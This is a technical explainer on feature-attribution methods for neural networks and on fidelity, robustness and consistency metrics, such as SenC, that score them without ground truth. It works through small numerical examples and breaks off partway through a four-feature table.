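# Black-box consistency metrics for feature-attribution explanations without ground truth

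## What feature attributions are and why their correctness cannot be checked directly

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of an input, that measure how much each part contributed to a model's prediction. In an image, the parts are pixels or patches of pixels, and the numbers are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture, called an attribution map or saliency map. People in medicine, finance and law use these maps to judge whether a neural network relies on sensible evidence. Dozens of procedures, called explainers, can produce them. Explainers often give different maps for the same prediction, and for almost every trained network nobody knows the correct map. Researchers have therefore devised scores that don't require knowing it. Consistency metrics, one family of these scores, change the input, or sometimes the network, and compare the resulting change in the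 prediction with the change in the explanation.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a crow on a branch a score of 0.9 for the class "bird". An explainer takes the network and the photograph and returns a map, perhaps with high values on the head, moderate values on the wing and values near zero on the sky. If the map is correct, the score depended mostly on the head. Someone who trusts the map might conclude that the network will still classify the crow as a bird against a different sky.

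### How the explainers work

The plain gradient measures how fast the class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. It can be near zero even for an important pixel, because a score that has levelled off no longer responds to small changes. Input times gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which gives a rough estimate of how much that pixel contributed to the score. Guided Backpropagation also works backwards from the score to the pixels, but it additionally discards negative gradients at every ReLU (a unit that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones).

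Integrated Gradients starts from an uninformative picture, often an all-black one, blends it step by step into the photograph and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies each average by the change in that pixel's value, and the results add up to the difference in score between the two pictures. DeepLift is designed to reach the same total with less computation. It compares every neuron's activation on the photograph with its activation on the uninformative picture, and passes the differences back to the pixels by fixed rules. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the score and distributes it backward through the neurons, layer by layer, keeping the sum constant until it reaches the pixels.

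Grad-CAM computes attributions at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. Each channel in that layer is a coarse grid showing where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score over its grid, adds the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph, so its maps tend to be smooth blobs.

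LIME repeatedly hides random parts of the photograph, records the score each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's attribution is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to those already present, taken over every possible order of adding features. The exact calculation needs a model output for every subset of features, which is infeasible beyond about twenty features according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, therefore estimates the values with a weighted regression on a sample of subsets.

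LIME and KernelSHAP need only black-box access, meaning they send inputs to the network and read its outputs. The other explainers in this list need gradients or activations from inside the network. A metric is also black-box if it uses only inputs, outputs and finished attribution maps. Such a metric can score any explainer, including one that needs the network's internals.

### Masks, superpixels and baseline values

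LIME and most metrics that score explainers have to remove parts of an image. They specify which parts with a mask, a pattern of ones and zeros with one entry per feature, where a one keeps the feature and a zero removes it. Masks over single pixels are impractical because a handwritten MNIST digit has 784 pixels, which allows 2^784 masks, and removing one pixel rarely changes anything. Researchers therefore group neighbouring pixels into superpixels and treat each group as one feature. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025), which introduced the SenC metric, uses groups of about 50 pixels, so a digit has roughly sixteen features and some 65,000 possible masks.

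An image network requires a value at every pixel, so removing a feature means replacing it with a baseline value. This is often zero, which usually means black; alternatives include the average colour of the training images and a blurred copy of the picture. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is zero for the crow's blackest plumage, which therefore receives no attribution however much the score depended on it. A photograph with most of its regions blacked out is also an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output on it may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs.

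Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline with the model f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients increases both inputs together, and each has an average gradient of 1/2 along the path, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so the attributions are (0, 1). The plain gradient at the same input is (1, 1). The three results differ even though the model and prediction are the same and every calculation is correct.

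### Why there is no ground truth

The ground truth is the set of correct attributions for a given network and input. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of metrics for explanations, gives the usual reason why it is missing. Writing it down would require knowing the network's internal reasoning, and people use explainers because they lack that knowledge. Researchers can build artificial models whose correct attributions they know in advance, but they have no such ground truth for a network trained on photographs.

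A human outline of the crow is not a substitute for a correct attribution map, because the map should show what the score depended on, not where the crow is. If most birds in the training photographs sat on branches, the score might depend on the branch. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) concerns models that make similar predictions on the same data but can differ in how they reach them. Two such networks could both give the crow 0.9, one because of the beak and the other because of the branch. Their correct maps would differ even though the photograph and outline were the same.

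Dembinsky and colleagues examine what a viewer can infer from looking at a heatmap. If the heatmap for an image of a bird centres on the bird, the network may be sound and the explainer faithful, or the network may be flawed and the explainer may have failed to show the flaw. If the heatmap centres on the background, it may be a faithful picture of a flawed network or a bad picture of a sound one. A viewer who judges by looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four cases, when the network is sound and the heatmap is faithful.

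*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recounts a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues in which seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, were all significantly worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. That is reason enough for clinicians not to use the maps for this purpose, but we cannot tell from the result whether the explainers misrepresented the network or the network relied on regions that a radiologist would ignore.

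The term "ground truth" adds to the difficulty because it can refer to a fact about the image rather than the model. In *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) use it for the position of a lesion in a synthetic mammogram, which they know exactly. A map that matches this position has what they call plausibility, meaning agreement with human labels, but it may still be wrong about the detector.

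Even complete knowledge of a model would not determine which attribution is correct. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data from a known formula, Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and trained a small network on it. The variable X₂ averages 2 and enters the formula with a slope of 1. If the network has learned the formula well, then for an input where X₂ equals 2, the plain gradient for X₂ is about 1, input times gradient is about 2, and Integrated Gradients with the average input as baseline is about 0. The values differ because the gradient measures sensitivity, input times gradient measures a contribution relative to zero, and Integrated Gradients measures a contribution relative to the average. An attribution can therefore be judged correct only after someone has specified what it should measure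 and against which baseline, which users of heatmaps seldom do.

### How far two maps agree

Different explainers score features on different scales, so researchers often compare only the order. For example, one explainer scores four superpixels of the crow photograph (head, wing, branch and sky) at 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and another scores them at 8, 9, 2 and 1. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first map and 2, 1, 3, 4 in the second. Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared rank differences. The ranks in this example differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and a complete reversal gives −1.

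Swapping branch and sky instead of head and wing would also have given 0.8, although few people care about the order of two regions that barely matter. The analyst also has to decide whether to rank attributions by value, which puts a strongly negative one last, or by absolute size, which puts it first.

Unlike Spearman correlation, structural similarity (SSIM) takes into account where the features lie in the picture. It slides a small window across both maps, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark inside the window, and averages the results over all positions. Identical maps score 1, but two maps that are blank almost everywhere can also score high because their blank areas match.

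Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explainers on tables, text and images, using rank correlation and five related measures. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over superpixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 over pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features may explain the contrast, but the explainers differed as well as the features. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to masked images, whereas SmoothGrad measures a sensitivity and Integrated Gradients a contribution, so by Koenen and Wright's reasoning a low correlation between those two is no surprise.

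A single explainer can also produce attributions that disagree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, describes how attributions change with the settings used to hide parts of the input.

Practitioners often find that explainers disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had encountered such disagreement. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed that people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite explainer, or did not know what to do.

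Agreement between explainers would not show that their maps are correct either. Koenen and Wright recount a result by Ancona and colleagues that, in ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants added at each neuron), the basic forms of LRP and DeepLift, with a baseline of zero, produce the same map as input times gradient. Matching maps from these three explainers therefore count as only one piece of evidence.

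### The several meanings of "consistency"

Dembinsky and colleagues gathered metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and sorted them by seven properties that an explanation should have:

- Parsimony: the output is short and simple.
- Plausibility: it fits human expectations.
- Coverage: every prediction gets an explanation.
- Fidelity: the output reflects the model's true reasoning.
- Continuity: similar inputs get similar explanations.
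- Consistency: repeated runs on the same input give the same output.
- Efficiency: the explainer is quick and works on many kinds of model.

Consistency in their sense is repeatability. The plain gradient has it automatically, while LIME, which draws its masks at random, can lack it.

Lago and colleagues use "consistency" for what Dembinsky and colleagues call continuity, and note that others call it stability or robustness. It means that maps should stay similar under small changes to the input, such as noise or a slight rotation. In their mammography example, the similarity between heatmaps, measured by SSIM and other metrics, fluctuated as the radiation dose and rotation changed, although the detector's accuracy held steady. They interpret this as inconsistent behaviour by the explainers. But accuracy over a whole set of images can hold steady while the detector's scores for individual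 images change, and a faithful map might have to change when the score does.

SHAP's theory defines its own "consistency" property, which compares two models. If a feature adds at least as much to the prediction in the first model as in the second, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the first model must be at least as large as in the second.

Tan uses "consistency" to mean that features that strongly affect the prediction should also strongly affect the explanation, and vice versa. If covering the crow's head drops the score from 0.9 to 0.3, the map should change a great deal, and if covering a patch of sky leaves the score at 0.9, the map should hardly change. From here on, "consistency" has this meaning, and "robustness" means that similar inputs get similar maps. An explainer that returned the same map for every photograph would be perfectly repeatable and robust,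 but it would not be consistent, because covering the crow's head would not change the map.

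## How consistency metrics differ from fidelity and robustness measures

Fidelity, robustness and consistency metrics differ in which two quantities they compare. For example, suppose someone covers a crow's head in a photograph, the model's score for "bird" falls by 0.6, and the explainer returns a new attribution map. Fidelity metrics compare the values in the original map with the drop of 0.6. Robustness metrics compare the change in the map with the change in the photograph, although they normally use much smaller changes than a covered head. Consistency metrics compare the change in the map with the drop of 0.6.

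In the formulas below, x is the input, f(x) is the network's score for the class in question, φ(x) is the attribution map, and φᵢ(x) is the map's value for feature i.

### Fidelity: the values in one map against changes in the output

If a map gives the head 0.5 and the wing 0.3, and the values are meant as contributions to the score, then removing both should lower the score by about 0.8. The infidelity measure, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, records how far such forecasts miss:

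INFD = E[ ( I · φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Here I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The product I · φ(x) multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and sums the results to give the predicted drop in the model's output. The inner bracket is the actual drop, and E averages the squared error over many random changes, so a perfect score is zero. For maps whose values are already contributions, I has a 1 for each removed feature and a 0 for the rest.

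The best map depends on how the tester draws I. In the earlier example, f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, removing either feature or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the tester only removes one feature at a time, the plain gradient (1, 1) predicts every drop exactly and has an infidelity of 0. If the tester always removes both, the gradient predicts a drop of 2 and has an infidelity of 1, while the map (1/2, 1/2) from Integrated Gradients is exact. If all three removals are equally likely, the infidelity is 1/3 for the gradient and 1/6 for Integrated Gradients. The best possible map, (2/3, 2/3), still has an infidelity of 1/9, because a map that predicted all three drops exactly would need two values that each equal 1 and also add up to 1.

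Yeh and colleagues proved that the attribution map with the lowest infidelity depends on how the test changes the input. It is the gradient when the test makes tiny changes to a single feature. It corresponds to occlusion, which covers each feature in turn and records the drop in the model's output, when the test removes one feature at a time. It corresponds to the Shapley value when the test uses one particular weighting of feature subsets. A good infidelity score may therefore mean only that the explainer's method resembles the test's.

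"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" also tests infidelity against human judgement. The experiment used images with a picture of a bird or a frog beside a caption, and two networks, one trained to rely on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from the maps which half a network had used. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimises infidelity, compared with 47% to 53% for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. But the changes used to measure infidelity in this test removed exactly the left or right half of the image, so the map that minimised it was designed to show which half mattered to the network, as the participants were asked to judge.

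Correlation measures ask less of a map. Ancona and colleagues proposed one called Sensitivity-n, which removes random subsets S of n features and correlates the total attribution of each subset with the drop in output:

Sensitivity-n = corr( Σ φᵢ(x) over i in S,  f(x) − f(x without S) )

No explainer makes the two sides equal for every n, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, so the measure uses Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation between two lists of numbers. Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, is a more general form. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, write it with the same ingredients as infidelity:

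FCOR = corr( I · φ(x),  f(x) − f(x − I) )

Doubling every attribution leaves a correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity. Correlation is therefore fairer for comparing explainers that use different scales, but less suitable for interpreting an attribution of 0.5 as a change of 0.5 in probability. Both measures are difficult to sample because the number of pixel subsets grows exponentially with image size, so a fixed number of random subsets covers a smaller fraction of them in larger images. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* therefore proposes removing random image segments instead of pixels.

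Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the features. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, removed pixels from the most to the least important according to the map, and plotted the class probability against the fraction removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve. Insertion runs the other way, adding the most important pixels first to an uninformative picture. With n features, the areas are approximately

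Deletion = (1/n) Σ f(x with the top k features removed)

Insertion = (1/n) Σ f(uninformative picture with the top k features restored)

where k runs from 1 to n. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. Suppose that removing the crow's head, wing, branch and sky in that order takes the score to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The deletion score is 0.1. A map with the reverse order, which removes the sky first, might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, for a deletion score of 0.525.

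Petsiuk and colleagues fill removed pixels with a constant value for deletion but start insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph. On a blank canvas, the restored pixels can form a misleading shape. For example, the network might classify an oval patch as a balloon. According to the online metric catalogue of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, adding the most relevant features first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first, but this holds only when both procedures use the same fill.

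The deletion score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the regions, so a map that gives the head 0.97 and the other three regions about 0.01 each can get the same score as one that gives the four regions 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* treats this as a defect and adds a penalty for values out of proportion to the network's response.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, make a broader objection: a test that removes features and records the drop is itself an attribution method. Using it to score an explainer measures how far two attribution methods agree. They tested this on BERT, a language model, which they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Their score was the average drop in probability after altering the top-ranked 20% of words:

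AOPC = (1/N) Σ ( p(original text) − p(altered text) )

Here p is the probability of the class BERT originally predicted, and the sum runs over N texts. When they deleted the words, the best explainer was leave-one-out, which also works by deleting words (0.541, against 0.477 for an explainer called Marg). Marg, which averages over likely alternatives, was best when they replaced the words with likely alternatives (0.391, against 0.378). A third explainer, HEDGE, came last in both tests but first when they blanked out the unimportant words, which resembles HEDGE's own procedure. Fidelity scores still have some value, but a ranking of explainers means little unless the removal method is reported with it.

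### Robustness: changes in the map against changes in the input

Robustness measures leave the network's output out of the formula. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a small distance r of the input:

SENS = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖  over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars measure the size of a difference, usually as ordinary straight-line distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, had earlier divided the change in the map by the change in the input, which gives the local Lipschitz estimate:

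L = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖  over the same neighbourhood

The Lipschitz constant L bounds how fast an explanation can change as the input changes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) stresses that this constant describes the explainer, not the network. Max-sensitivity can never exceed L times r, the radius of the neighborhood around the input. But in a ReLU network, the gradient can jump between two arbitrarily close inputs, so L can be infinite while max-sensitivity stays finite. A third measure, average sensitivity, replaces the maximum with an average, so a few isolated jumps no longer determine the score.

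Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the nearby input that changes the explanation most. On MNIST digits, they found large changes for every explainer they tried, with the largest for LIME. On a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found an altered copy that looks the same and gets almost the same probability from the network (0.7307 instead of 0.7308), but has a very different gradient map. The search uses a limited number of evaluations, so the true maximum may be larger. They consider no value of L ideal in itself and use it only to compare explainers.

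The near-identical probabilities matter because an explainer's map has less reason to change when the network's output barely does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe robustness as stability under changes too slight to affect the prediction much, but their formula does not check that the prediction stays nearly the same. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine text, images and other data, includes this condition in its definition. Dembinsky and colleagues found that some authors include it and others do not. Without it, a robustness score also falls when the map rightly changes along with the prediction. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out that limiting L makes explanations insensitive to all small changes in the input, including those that alter the prediction.

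A robustness score also depends on the network. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proved that networks whose output varies smoothly around an input are better suited to robust explanations. A linear model is the extreme case. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) converts the expected change Δ in a map under small noise into a score of 1/(1 + Δ), and its example of a perfect 1 is the model f(x) = w · x, whose gradient is w at every input. That score comes from the model's simplicity, and the same explainer could score badly on another model.

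The Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is a recent measure that compares maps across whole texts. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, compute SHAP values for many texts, form N pairs of texts with the same label, and average the similarity of the two maps in each pair:

ESS = (1/N) Σ cos( φ(x), φ(x′) )

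Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The shared label is a weak substitute for closeness between inputs. Two positive film reviews can praise different things in different words, in which case a faithful explainer should give them different maps. A low ESS may therefore reflect varied texts as much as an unstable explainer.

On the test sentences of SST-2, a set of film reviews, the ESS was 0.110 for BERT and 0.200 for RoBERTa, a related language model. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered BERT's score to 0.095, a statistically significant drop. But both BERT averages come from pairs of different texts with the same label, so neither measures how much a sentence's map changed when that sentence was reworded.

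RoBERTa had the higher ESS in all eight comparisons, which covered two collections of reviews with original and reworded texts, but BERT had the higher fidelity every time (0.020 against 0.0025 on the SST-2 test sentences). This fits the idea that stability and fidelity are different properties. The evidence is weak, because the paper describes its fidelity score once as the drop in probability after masking the top five features and once as a correlation between SHAP sums and the model's outputs.

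### Consistency: changes in the map against changes in the output

Consistency metrics compare more than one map and also take the model's output into account. SenC masks parts of an image, records how much each mask changes the prediction and the map, and checks whether the same features are responsible for both changes. COSE applies a similar idea to the predicted class. According to Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), the maps for an image and its transformed copy should have a high SSIM if the network assigns the two images to the same class, and a low one if it assigns them to different classes. Tan presents SenC as an addition to fidelity and robustness measures, arguing that each kind of score covers only one property of an explanation.

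A constant map, which gives the same attributions for every input, shows how robustness differs from fidelity and consistency. Its max-sensitivity and Lipschitz estimate are 0 and its ESS is 1, the best possible values. Yeh and colleagues call it optimal for sensitivity but vacuous as an explanation, and *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) concludes that sensitivity should never be the only measure of an explanation. A constant map usually has poor fidelity, because the same attributions would have to predict the effect of removing features from every input. The exception is a linear model, whose gradient w is constant and predicts every change in output exactly, so its infidelity is 0.

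Real explainers can come close to a constant map in a subtler way. Decker and colleagues compared seven gradient-based explainers on five image networks, and Guided Backpropagation had the lowest average sensitivity on three of them. On VGG16, for example, it scored 0.515, against 0.994 for the plain gradient. Yet Subhash and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation was among the explainers whose maps were hard to interpret as evidence of what a network had learned, even when the network had trained on random labels. One suspected reason is that such maps partly trace the edges in the image. A little noise barely moves edges, so a map that follows them will look robust whatever the network does.

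Fidelity and robustness can also conflict. Yeh and colleagues designed an explainer, Square, to minimise infidelity when the tester removes square patches. On ImageNet photographs, it had the lowest infidelity of the explainers they measured (0.04, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the others), as expected from its design, but also the highest max-sensitivity (1.33, against 0.41 to 1.16). A map can therefore predict the network's output well and still change a great deal between similar photographs.

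Making a map more stable does not always make it less faithful. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad's averaging lowered both max-sensitivity (from 0.86 to 0.23) and infidelity (from 4.12 to 1.84) on MNIST digits. Yeh and colleagues also proved that if a map varies much more than the network's output around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Some instability is noise unrelated to the network, and removing it improves both measures. Smoothing further pushes the map towards a constant one.

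The reason for measuring the model's output is clearest when that output changes abruptly. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000 euros and scores all other applicants on their credit history. Two applicants with the same history earn 29,990 and 30,010 euros. A correct explanation attributes the refusal to income and the other applicant's score largely to credit history, so it has to change sharply over a difference of 20 euros. Robustness measures penalise the explainer for this change, whereas a consistency metric gives it credit because the decision changed sharply too.

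Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the same problem by asking whether explanations should be robust if the model is not. Their answer depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the bank's model needs to see the jump. Someone who wants to learn about what the model predicts may prefer explanations limited to features the model uses steadily. For that purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would want explanations to be even more robust than the model.

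Fidelity measures and consistency metrics both use the change in the model's output, but they evaluate different things. Infidelity is computed from one map and many outputs, so it can evaluate a single heatmap, such as one a doctor is reading. A consistency metric requires a new map for every altered input, so its score describes the explainer's behavior across all those inputs. If an explainer computed good maps and then mirrored each one from left to right, fidelity would drop sharply because the attributions would be in the wrong places. SenC would give the same score, because mirroring doesn't change the rank correlation between any two maps.

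The extra maps also require a lot of computation. Tan uses 5,000 masks per image, each requiring another run of the explainer, and leaves out LIME because LIME needs many model outputs for every map. Fidelity measures run the explainer only once, so they don't have this problem with slow explainers.

### The assumption that similar decisions have similar reasons

Comparing the change in an attribution map with the change in an output makes sense only if the network's reasoning and its output change together. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the Prediction Assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define it to mean that, when two inputs are similar, a model's outputs are similar if and only if its reasoning is similar. They derived the assumption from tests other researchers were already using and left open whether it is true.

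The "if and only if" combines the claim that similar decisions must come from similar reasoning with the claim that dissimilar decisions must come from dissimilar reasoning. Since an explanation is supposed to represent the reasoning, similar decisions should have similar explanations, and dissimilar decisions should have dissimilar ones. Robustness measures with a condition on the prediction use only the first claim, while consistency metrics need both. Fidelity measures need neither, though Jacovi and Goldberg find that tests which erase features rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. The model x₁ · x₂ violates this assumption, which is why no map could reach an infidelity of 0 for this model under all three removals.

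A model can reach similar decisions through different reasoning. Ju and colleagues make this point against studies that search for two similar sentences with the same predicted label but different attribution maps, then blame the explainer for the difference. A two-label classifier that reasoned at random would still give both sentences the same label half the time, so matching labels are weak evidence that the model processed them the same way. Comparing predicted probabilities is a stricter test, but a probability can also stay the same while the features behind it change.

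An explainer can be correct and still score poorly on robustness and consistency metrics. For example, the model f = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of two inputs. At (1, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only the first input affects the output. At (0.99, 1) the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1). Both attribution maps are correct, but they differ completely even though the output is the same. The local Lipschitz estimate, which measures robustness, is at least 100, and a consistency metric would also give the explainer a poor score. Something similar could happen in an image network that recognises a crow from either its beak or its wing.

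Different decisions can also come from the same reasoning. If f = 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ rises from 1 to 2 while x₂ stays at 1, the output rises from 3 to 5, but the model applies the same weights and the gradient is (2, 1) both times. Input times gradient does change, from (2, 1) to (4, 1). Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on whether the attributions measure contributions, which normally have to change when the output does, or sensitivities, which need not. As a result, a consistency metric can favour one kind of explainer over another even when both are correct.

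Similarity is also hard to define, because inputs that look alike to people may not be alike to the network. In adversarial examples, alterations too small to see can make a network confidently choose another class. Subhash and colleagues describe a remedy from Agarwal and colleagues, which measures the distance between two inputs by the activations they produce inside the network, but a black-box metric has no access to those activations. Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption covers only similar inputs, and a masked photograph of a crow, with much of the image blacked out, is hardly similar to the original. The masked photograph is also out of distribution. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe out-of-distribution inputs as a major concern for tests that alter inputs.

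Some metrics change the network instead of the input. A second version of SenC, for example, masks groups of weights and compares the predictions and maps before and after. This test is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Networks that make the same predictions but differ in their internal reasoning are direct counterexamples to this assumption. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* adds that someone can deliberately choose such a network to mislead explainers, and that some evaluation methods then rate the false explanations highly.

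These exceptions limit what a single comparison can prove. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the Prediction Assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one bad pair of inputs can be enough to disprove it, while proving it would require covering a very large number of inputs. Even a disproof holds only if the network used the same reasoning for both inputs, which a black-box test cannot establish. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explainer to fail in some cases, since an explanation simplifies the reasoning it describes, and they recommend graded scores for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space. Consistency metrics are graded, and averaging them over many inputs reduces the effect of one misleading pair, but it does not correct for a network that regularly reaches the same output through different reasoning.

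The table sets the three families side by side.

| Family | What is compared | What is scored | What a constant map gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (infidelity, correlation measures, deletion and insertion) | Values in the map with changes in the output | One map for one input | Usually a poor score, except where the map happens to fit, as the gradient of a linear model does |
| Robustness (max-sensitivity, Lipschitz estimate, ESS) | Changes in the map with changes in the input, or maps for inputs with the same label | The explainer's maps for similar inputs | A perfect score: 0 for max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate, 1 for ESS |
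| Consistency (SenC, COSE) | Changes in the map with changes in the output | The explainer's behaviour over many altered inputs or networks | SenC: no meaningful score, since the map never changes. COSE: full marks when the class stays the same, none when it changes |

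## Sensitivity Consistency: comparing what moves the prediction with what moves the explanation

An attribution map can highlight one feature that matters but omit others that matter just as much. Suppose a map for an image of a crow on a branch marks only the crow's head, while the network relies equally on the branch. Removing the head lowers the score, so the map passes a test that removes its top-ranked feature. Tan's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision*, describes such tests as checking necessity (the highlighted features matter) but not sufficiency (the map highlights every feature that matters). Sensitivity Consistency (SenC) is meant to check both.

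### How SenC builds its two maps

Tan first divides the image into superpixels with SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and then draws a large number of random masks over them. The network classifies every masked image. If P is its confidence on the original image and Pᵢ its confidence under mask i, the change is ΔPᵢ = |P − Pᵢ|. The prediction sensitivity of feature k is

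S_pred(k) = Σ (1 − ΔPᵢ) · Mᵢ(k)

where the sum runs over all masks, and Mᵢ(k) is 1 if mask i keeps feature k and 0 if it removes it.

Suppose one mask keeps the crow's head and the sky, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The change is 0.2, so the mask has a weight of 0.8, which SenC adds to the totals for the head and the sky. Another mask keeps the wing and the sky, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so SenC adds only 0.3 to the totals for the wing and the sky. Over thousands of masks, the head gets a large total because the score stays closer to 0.9 whenever the head is visible. The sky gets a lower total because it appears with the head in some masks and without it in others. A high value in this map means that keeping the feature helps preserve the original prediction.

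The explanation sensitivity uses the same sum with a different weight. The explainer produces a new map φ(xᵢ) for each masked image xᵢ, and the weight is the Spearman correlation ρ between the new map and the original one:

S_expl(k) = Σ ρ( φ(x), φ(xᵢ) ) · Mᵢ(k)

A feature gets a high value here if the explainer's map tends to keep its order when that feature is visible. The final score is one more Spearman correlation, this time between the two sensitivity maps:

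SenC = ρ( S_expl, S_pred )

Tan considers opposite orders improbable and so expects averages over many images to lie between 0 and 1, but one of the published averages is slightly negative (−0.012).

The weighted sum of masks comes from RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues designed to explain networks whose internals are inaccessible. RISE defines a pixel's importance as the network's expected score over all masks that keep that pixel. It weights each mask by the score, whereas SenC uses the absolute change in the score. SenC's prediction map therefore records how strongly a feature affects the score but not in which direction, so the two methods can disagree about evidence against a class. If the crow sits behind the bars of a cage, and removing the bars raises the "bird" score from 0.6 to 0.9, RISE gives the bars a low value because the score is lower when they are visible. SenC gives them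 a high value because keeping them holds the score near the original 0.6.

RISE and SenC also use different masks. RISE generates a coarse grid of ones and zeros and enlarges it with smooth transitions to avoid sharp artificial edges in the masked images. According to *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020), the smoothing also reflects an intuition that importance is a matter of degree and that pixels near an important pixel are often important too. SenC removes whole superpixels, which creates hard edges but leaves only a short list of features to rank.

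SenC's explanation map has a close precedent in *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021). *RELAX* explains a representation, the list of numbers into which a network converts an image before any classification. It masks the image at random, measures the cosine similarity between the original and masked representations, and weights each mask by that similarity. SenC does the same with an attribution map in place of the representation, so its explanation map shows which parts of the photograph the explainer's output depends on.

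### A model with four features

A small model makes the arithmetic visible. The following calculation is original and does not come from Tan's paper. Take

f = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄

at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), where the output is 1, with a baseline value of zero. Six masks keep exactly two of the four features. The explainer is input times gradient, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for the original input and replaces the attribution of every removed feature with zero. Two attributions then tie at zero, so each gets the average of the ranks that the pair occupies, and the formula for lists without ties does not apply.

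| Features kept | Output | Prediction weight, 1 − ΔP | New attribution map | Explanation weight, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0.949 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0) | 0.632 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0.1) | 0.316 |
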